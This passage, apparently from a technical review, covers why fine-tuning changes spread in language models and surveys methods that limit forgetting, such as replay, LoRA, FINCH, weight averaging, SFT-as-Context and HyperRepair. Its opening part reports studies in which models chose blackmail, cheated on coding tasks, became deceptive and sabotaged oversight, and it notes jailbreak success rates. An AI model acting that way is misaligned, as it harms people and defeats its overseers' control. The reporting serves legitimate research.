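These successes came after many attempts, and they do not show that good behaviour usually spreads. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies Claude's internal workings, says that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. For example, in *Teaching Claude Why*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never chose blackmail after training on dilemmas like those in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Even after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe.

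### What decides whether a change spreads

Whether a narrow change spreads seems to depend first on what the examples imply about their author. If the user asks for insecure code for a security class, the request gives an innocent explanation for the flaws. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) uses this idea as a training method. Prompts that ask for an unwanted trait during training can suppress the trait later, when the prompts are absent. The instruction accounts for the bad reply, so the example gives less reason to shift the mixture towards a different author.

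The form of the text matters too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found that fine-tuning models on the villain stories that activated the persona features did not reliably make them misaligned, but fine-tuning them on questions and answers that a model had written from the same content did. A likely reason is that ordinary novelists write about villains, so a story about a villain is little evidence that its author is one. But the experiment changed both the format and the wording, so it does not show which was responsible.

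The way Anthropic's stories about well-behaved AIs were made and used may explain why they succeeded despite this result. The stories were also written by a language model, and the developers trained a base model on them before teaching it to chat. They described AI characters and their reasons, which may have made them more relevant to how the model would later behave as an assistant. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not know which features of the stories matter.

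The share of bad examples also matters. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect data in sets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, or when 75% of the code was incorrect. The toxic persona feature was already more active at 5% incorrect data, when the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. The feature also became more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored zero on the same test, but was more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

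Finally, developers can directly penalise the spread of behaviour to unrelated questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* describes work by Soligo and colleagues, who add a KL-divergence term to the loss to look for ways a model can learn the narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. Developers calculate such a penalty on a particular set of prompts, so its protection elsewhere depends on how well those prompts represent users' questions.

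## Methods for specialising a model while keeping its other abilities

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

InstructGPT lost some of its other abilities during RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured the losses on two reading tests, a common-sense test, and French-to-English translation. They called these losses an "alignment tax" because they came with training the model to follow instructions better.

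The training already had a KL penalty, but it covered only replies to customers' prompts. Mixing in pretraining data added a term for ordinary text:

objective = average over sampled replies of ( reward − β × ln( p / q ) ) + γ × average over pretraining text of ln p

Here p is a text's probability under the model in training, q is its probability under the SFT model, and γ is the weight of the added term, which reuses the pretraining objective. Adding this term greatly reduced the losses in other abilities, and people liked the replies about as much as before. The main obstacle for other developers is that they rarely have a model's pretraining data.

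### Replay with text the model writes itself

Researchers call training on old data alongside new data "replay". Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, show that a model's own text can replace the missing data. They freeze a copy of the model before fine-tuning, sample text from it, and use this loss:

loss = loss on the new task + λ × KL(frozen copy, model in training)

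The KL divergence is averaged over the sampled text and weighted by λ. In the earlier example, SFT on "cat" as a good pet also raised "cat" from 5% to about a third of the answers to "Which pet barks?" If that question were the only replay text, the change would have a KL divergence of 0.26 nats. At λ = 10, a value Marek and colleagues often used, this would add 2.6 to the loss. Learning "cat" perfectly would reduce the loss by only 1.6, so to lower the total, the model would have to learn it with less effect on the barking question.

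To get varied text from a chat model, the researchers gave Llama 3.2 1B Instruct only the special token that marks the start of a text. Its outputs resembled pretraining data and included the title of a medical trial, an essay on Cinderella and a Python program.

They then fine-tuned the model on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the model's scores on science and general knowledge, but the KL term prevented almost all of this decline. It worked equally well with text the model had generated and with pretraining data from Olmo 3. Training on the Olmo 3 text with the usual next-token loss caused more forgetting than using no replay, possibly because the model had to learn unfamiliar text.

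Replay works less well when a model has little spare capacity. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two copies of a model with 6 million parameters. The copy pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but the copy pretrained on 17,000 could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English. Some small models now train on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, so this limit could matter in practice. However, most of the experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and only the Verilog test used one with a billion.

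Replay adds computation during training but none when the model runs. It also lets developers use a high learning rate with little forgetting, which shortens training.

### LoRA

LoRA needs no data from earlier training. It freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16 (the width of the thin matrices), training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers can add the product to the original weights afterwards, so the tuned model takes no more computation to run.

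*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with training all the weights of Llama 2 7B. The table shows results for LoRA at rank 256, the highest rank tested. The new-task score comes from HumanEval for code and GSM8K for mathematics. "Other abilities" is the average score on three tests of common sense and school science, sometimes measured at a different point in training from the new-task score.

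| Training data | New task, all weights | New task, LoRA | Other abilities, all weights | Other abilities, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code, 20 billion tokens | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| mathematical web pages, up to 20 billion tokens | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| mathematics questions and answers | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

On raw code, LoRA scored 4 points lower than full training on the new task but 7 points higher on other tasks. On mathematical web pages, it scored 9 points lower on the new task and almost no higher on the others. LoRA did best on programming questions and answers, where at rank 256 it matched full training on the new task and preserved more of the model's other abilities. Lower ranks learned less. After four passes through these examples, LoRA scored 35.8% on HumanEval at rank 16, 41.7% at rank 64 and 49.8% at rank 256. The model's programs also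 stayed more varied with LoRA than with full training.

*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA usually forgot less than full training even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, which suggests that LoRA doesn't forget less only because it learns less. At high learning rates, though, LoRA could forget more. Marek and colleagues found that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full training in a model with 205 million parameters. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage, because its results depend heavily on such settings.

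*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) penalises changes to the weights that matter most for a sample of older data. This reduced forgetting by roughly 4 percentage points compared with plain LoRA. More varied samples protected more abilities, but a strong penalty slowed or limited learning.

### Learning rates that follow the loss

A low learning rate reduces forgetting but needs more training steps. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, lower the rate only when the loss is high. Leaving out a small constant for stability, their method, FINCH, sets:

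learning rate = base rate / √( recent average loss )

If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold, up to a fixed maximum. Most schedules instead lower the rate for most of training.

The formula comes from an upper bound on how much the old tasks' loss can rise in one step. To a first approximation, this rise is at most a constant times the size of the weight change, which is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. The gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, and this gap is at most a constant times the square root of the training loss. Dividing the learning rate by that square root therefore keeps the main part of the bound the same at every step. An upper bound on forgetting doesn't prove that the schedule is the best one.

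The next table shows results for learning facts about 200 invented authors. "Other" is the average change on four general tests, in percentage points.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts | Qwen3-4B, other | Llama 3 8B, new facts | Llama 3 8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 53.5% | 0 | 52.8% | 0 |
| SFT | 83.5% | −9.6 | 83.3% | −9.0 |
| SFT, low learning rate | 65.8% | −1.5 | 69.5% | −1.4 |
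| LoRA | 82.3% | −7.4 | 82.0% | −5.3 |
| averaging weights with the original | 82.5% | −15.7 | 80.8% | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3% | +0.1 | 84.3% | −1.2 |

Across these two models and three tasks, FINCH reduced the total loss on general tests by 93%. Qwen3-4B's stated confidence still became less accurate, but by less than it did after SFT.

The comparison probably favours FINCH somewhat. For the other methods, Prashant and colleagues chose the version that scored best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues criticised this practice because it can hide settings that cause much less forgetting. The low-rate run may also have needed more steps.

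Other methods change which examples or tokens the model learns from. In *Learn More, Forget Less*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make one pass through the data, then keep the examples whose gradients are the most typical in size. Training on half of the data, chosen this way, gave better answers in medicine, law and finance than training on all of it, and they report much less forgetting. Leaving out unusual material is riskier when that material contains the new knowledge. In the tests by Prashant and colleagues, a method that ignored high-loss tokens raised Qwen3-4B's score on the new facts only from 53.5% to 53.8%.

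### Averaging the weights

Developers can also move a tuned model part of the way back towards the original:

new weights = (1 − α) × original weights + α × tuned weights

For small changes, setting α to 0.5 would keep about half of the improvement on the new task and cut the KL divergence on old prompts to a quarter, because the divergence grows with the square of the distance. For larger changes, either estimate may be wrong.

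*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested weight averaging on OpenLLaMA-3B. As preference training raised the reward, the model kept getting worse at translation and reading comprehension. Averaging its weights with those from before preference training gave a better trade-off between reward and forgetting than nearly all the alternatives, including early stopping, LoRA and penalties on weight changes. Choosing a separate averaging ratio for different groups of layers improved the trade-off further.

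Averaging also beat replay on two of three groups of tests, even when there was four times as much replay data as preference-training data. The researchers suggest that the replay sample, about 0.01% of the pretraining data, was too small to represent the rest. Marek and colleagues' results suggest that the type of loss matters too, since a KL term protected abilities better than next-token training on the same text.

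Averaging did much worse in tests by Prashant and colleagues, causing more forgetting than SFT alone. They chose the averaging settings by the score on the new task, which could favour weights far from the original model's. But Harmon and colleagues also found, across a wide range of models, that merging did not reliably reduce forgetting.

Merging several specialists is a different problem because their changes can conflict. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) tested models with 1 to 64 billion parameters and found that larger models and instruction-tuned models were easier to merge. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that merging is not always reliable. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) lists opposite changes to the same weight as one cause of failure and notes that tests can miss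 the damage.

### Using the tuned model's answer as context

Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, use the original and fine-tuned models together without changing the weights of either. The fine-tuned model answers the request first. The original model then receives the request, that answer and an instruction to treat the answer as helpful unless it contains concrete errors, and writes the final reply.

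The test used 19 pairs of models, each made up of a model that could already follow instructions and a version tuned with SFT for mathematics, programming or estimating the nutrients in a meal. SFT had lowered general scores by an average of 33.2 percentage points across 11 measurements. Two of these, both from the three nutrition models, fell by about 76 points each, while the other nine fell by about 24 on average. One nutrition model answered "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

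| Test | Original | Tuned | SFT-as-Context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 AIME, mathematics models | 11.3% | 56.0% | 53.8% |
| following instructions, mathematics models | 71.3% | 52.7% | 69.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), coding models | 20.1% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| questions in a conversation, coding models | 95.9% | 62.2% | 93.1% |
| recognising requests not about food, nutrition models | 98.8% | 22.6% | 98.0% |

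On average, SFT-as-Context kept 92.0% of the gains from SFT and recovered 94.2% of the losses. A second attempt alone does not explain these results. When the original model received its own first answer as context, its average nutrition error rose slightly for meals described in English, from 35.3 to 36.6, and fell from 85.6 to 77.4 for meals described in other languages. With SFT-as-Context, the error was 18.4 for English and 63.6 for other languages. The tuned model did not regain its general abilities when it received its own answer.

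The method needs two models at run time, but the second reply is usually short. For mathematics and programming, it added at most 13% to the tokens the tuned model had already written. The original model can also be a commercial one whose weights are secret. Answers from a tuned Qwen3-4B reduced the average nutrition error of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash from 17.4 to 14.1, which is lower than either model's error alone.

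Tang and colleagues explain the results with a mixture over tasks, much as Kotha and colleagues explained forgetting. Adding the tuned model's answer raises the weight of the specialist task in the original model, without changing how the model answers once it has identified the task. For unrelated requests, their proof assumes that the added answer takes little weight away from the right task. Because this assumption is most of what they need to show, the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

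The original model can also rely too heavily on the context. In a test with models altered to stop refusing harmful requests, attacks succeeded 17% of the time against the original models, 71% against the altered models, and 62% against the originals when their context included the altered models' answers. The instruction did not mention safety, and a different one might help.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

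Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, add a small network to a tuned model whose weights stay fixed. The network reads the model's internal activity and corrects it just before the model computes its token scores:

repaired activity = tuned model's activity + gate × correction

The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the prompt. Training pushes it towards 1 for general prompts and towards 0 for specialist ones.

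HyperRepair generates such a network for each tuned model, so a developer doesn't have to train one each time. It first trains repair networks for several models tuned from the same original. A second network then learns to predict a repair network's weights from how fine-tuning changed a model's activity on 150 general prompts. This second network can produce a repair network for a new model without further training or any examples of the new model's speciality.

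In the main test, the researchers trained HyperRepair on nine specialities and used it to repair models tuned for three others, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The repaired models kept 99.5% of the tuned models' specialist score and reached 93.4% of the original models' general score. The tuned models had kept about 82% of that general score without repair, so HyperRepair recovered about 62% of the loss. On the three tests that require written mathematics or code, tuning had lowered the average from 44% to 14%, and the repair raised it to 29%.

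Some of the gain may be new learning, since the repairs train on labelled general examples. One repaired Qwen model averaged 67%, above the original's 63%. Using a single repair for all the Qwen models reduced the gain of about 7 points in the general score by only 2.2 points, so most of the gain did not depend on tailoring the repair.

The added network has about 0.13% as many weights as the model and runs for every token. The tuned models in this study used LoRA, so developers who still have the separate adapter could use a simpler method, switching it off for general prompts, which restores the original model exactly. HyperRepair would be more useful where the adapter's weights are already merged into the model, but the study did not test such models.

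### Prompting and separate specialists

Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it cannot cause forgetting, but it may achieve less than training. For InstructGPT, two researchers each spent an hour looking for a prompt that made GPT-3 follow instructions. People preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with the best of their prompts in 71%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these figures correspond to reward gaps of 1.73 and 0.90, so the prompt closed about half the gap. A long prompt also adds to the cost of every request.

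Another option is to keep a separate specialist model and send it only the requests that need it. This preserves the original model's abilities if the router, the program that chooses between the models, makes no mistakes. But some requests need both models' abilities. Tang, Hua and colleagues tested mathematics problems that also set rules for the reply, such as using only lowercase letters. Always choosing the better of the two models' replies would have given a correct answer that followed the rules on 27.2% of problems, compared with 30.7% for SFT-as-Context.

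*CPR for LLMs* (2026) uses a small trained router to switch between the original model and the specialist within a reply, using the specialist only for tokens where the original is likely to fail. In four combinations of model and subject, this beat SFT on the specialist task and fully recovered the lost general ability. It was also much faster than running both models for every token.

Averaging the two models' token probabilities worked less well in the nutrition tests. The tuned Qwen3-8B gave the word "contributes" such a high probability that the combination recognised only 11% of requests that were not about food, compared with 96% for SFT-as-Context.

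### Comparing the methods

The table gives one main result for each method. "Extra data" means anything beyond examples of the new task.

| Method and study | Extra data | Extra cost when running | New task | Other abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pretraining data in RLHF, Ouyang and colleagues | original pretraining text | none | people liked replies about as much | losses greatly reduced |
| self-generated replay, Marek and colleagues | none | none | learned four simple tasks in turn | no forgetting of those tasks |
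| LoRA on raw code, Biderman and colleagues | none | none | 22.4%, against 26.3% with full training | 61.7%, against 54.5% |
| FINCH on new facts (Qwen3-4B), Prashant and colleagues | none | none | 83.3%, against 83.5% with SFT | +0.1 points, against −9.6 |
| weight averaging, Lin and colleagues | none | none | some reward lost | better trade-off than most methods tested |
| SFT-as-Context, Tang, Hua and colleagues | none | second model and second reply | 92.0% of the gain kept | 94.2% of the loss recovered |
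| HyperRepair, Tang, Wang and colleagues | general examples and other tuned models | 0.13% more weights | 99.5% of the tuned score | 93.4% of the original score |
| switching by token, *CPR for LLMs* | labels for where the original fails | second model, used for some tokens | better than SFT | loss fully recovered |
| prompting GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues | none | longer prompt | about half of the preference gap closed | weights unchanged |

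These figures cannot be used to rank the methods. The last two percentages, for SFT-as-Context and HyperRepair, look similar but measure different things. SFT-as-Context recovered 94% of the score lost in tuning, and HyperRepair recovered 62%. Scores rose from 56% to about 98% of the original with SFT-as-Context, and from 82% to about 93% with HyperRepair.

The studies also test general abilities differently. Many of the tests for SFT-as-Context check whether a reply follows an instruction about format or language, an ability the model can often recover with the right context. The tests for LoRA mostly use multiple-choice questions, which can miss a decline in written answers. Direct comparisons within one study are more informative, but their results still depend on how the researchers chose the settings, as the conflicting results for weight averaging show.
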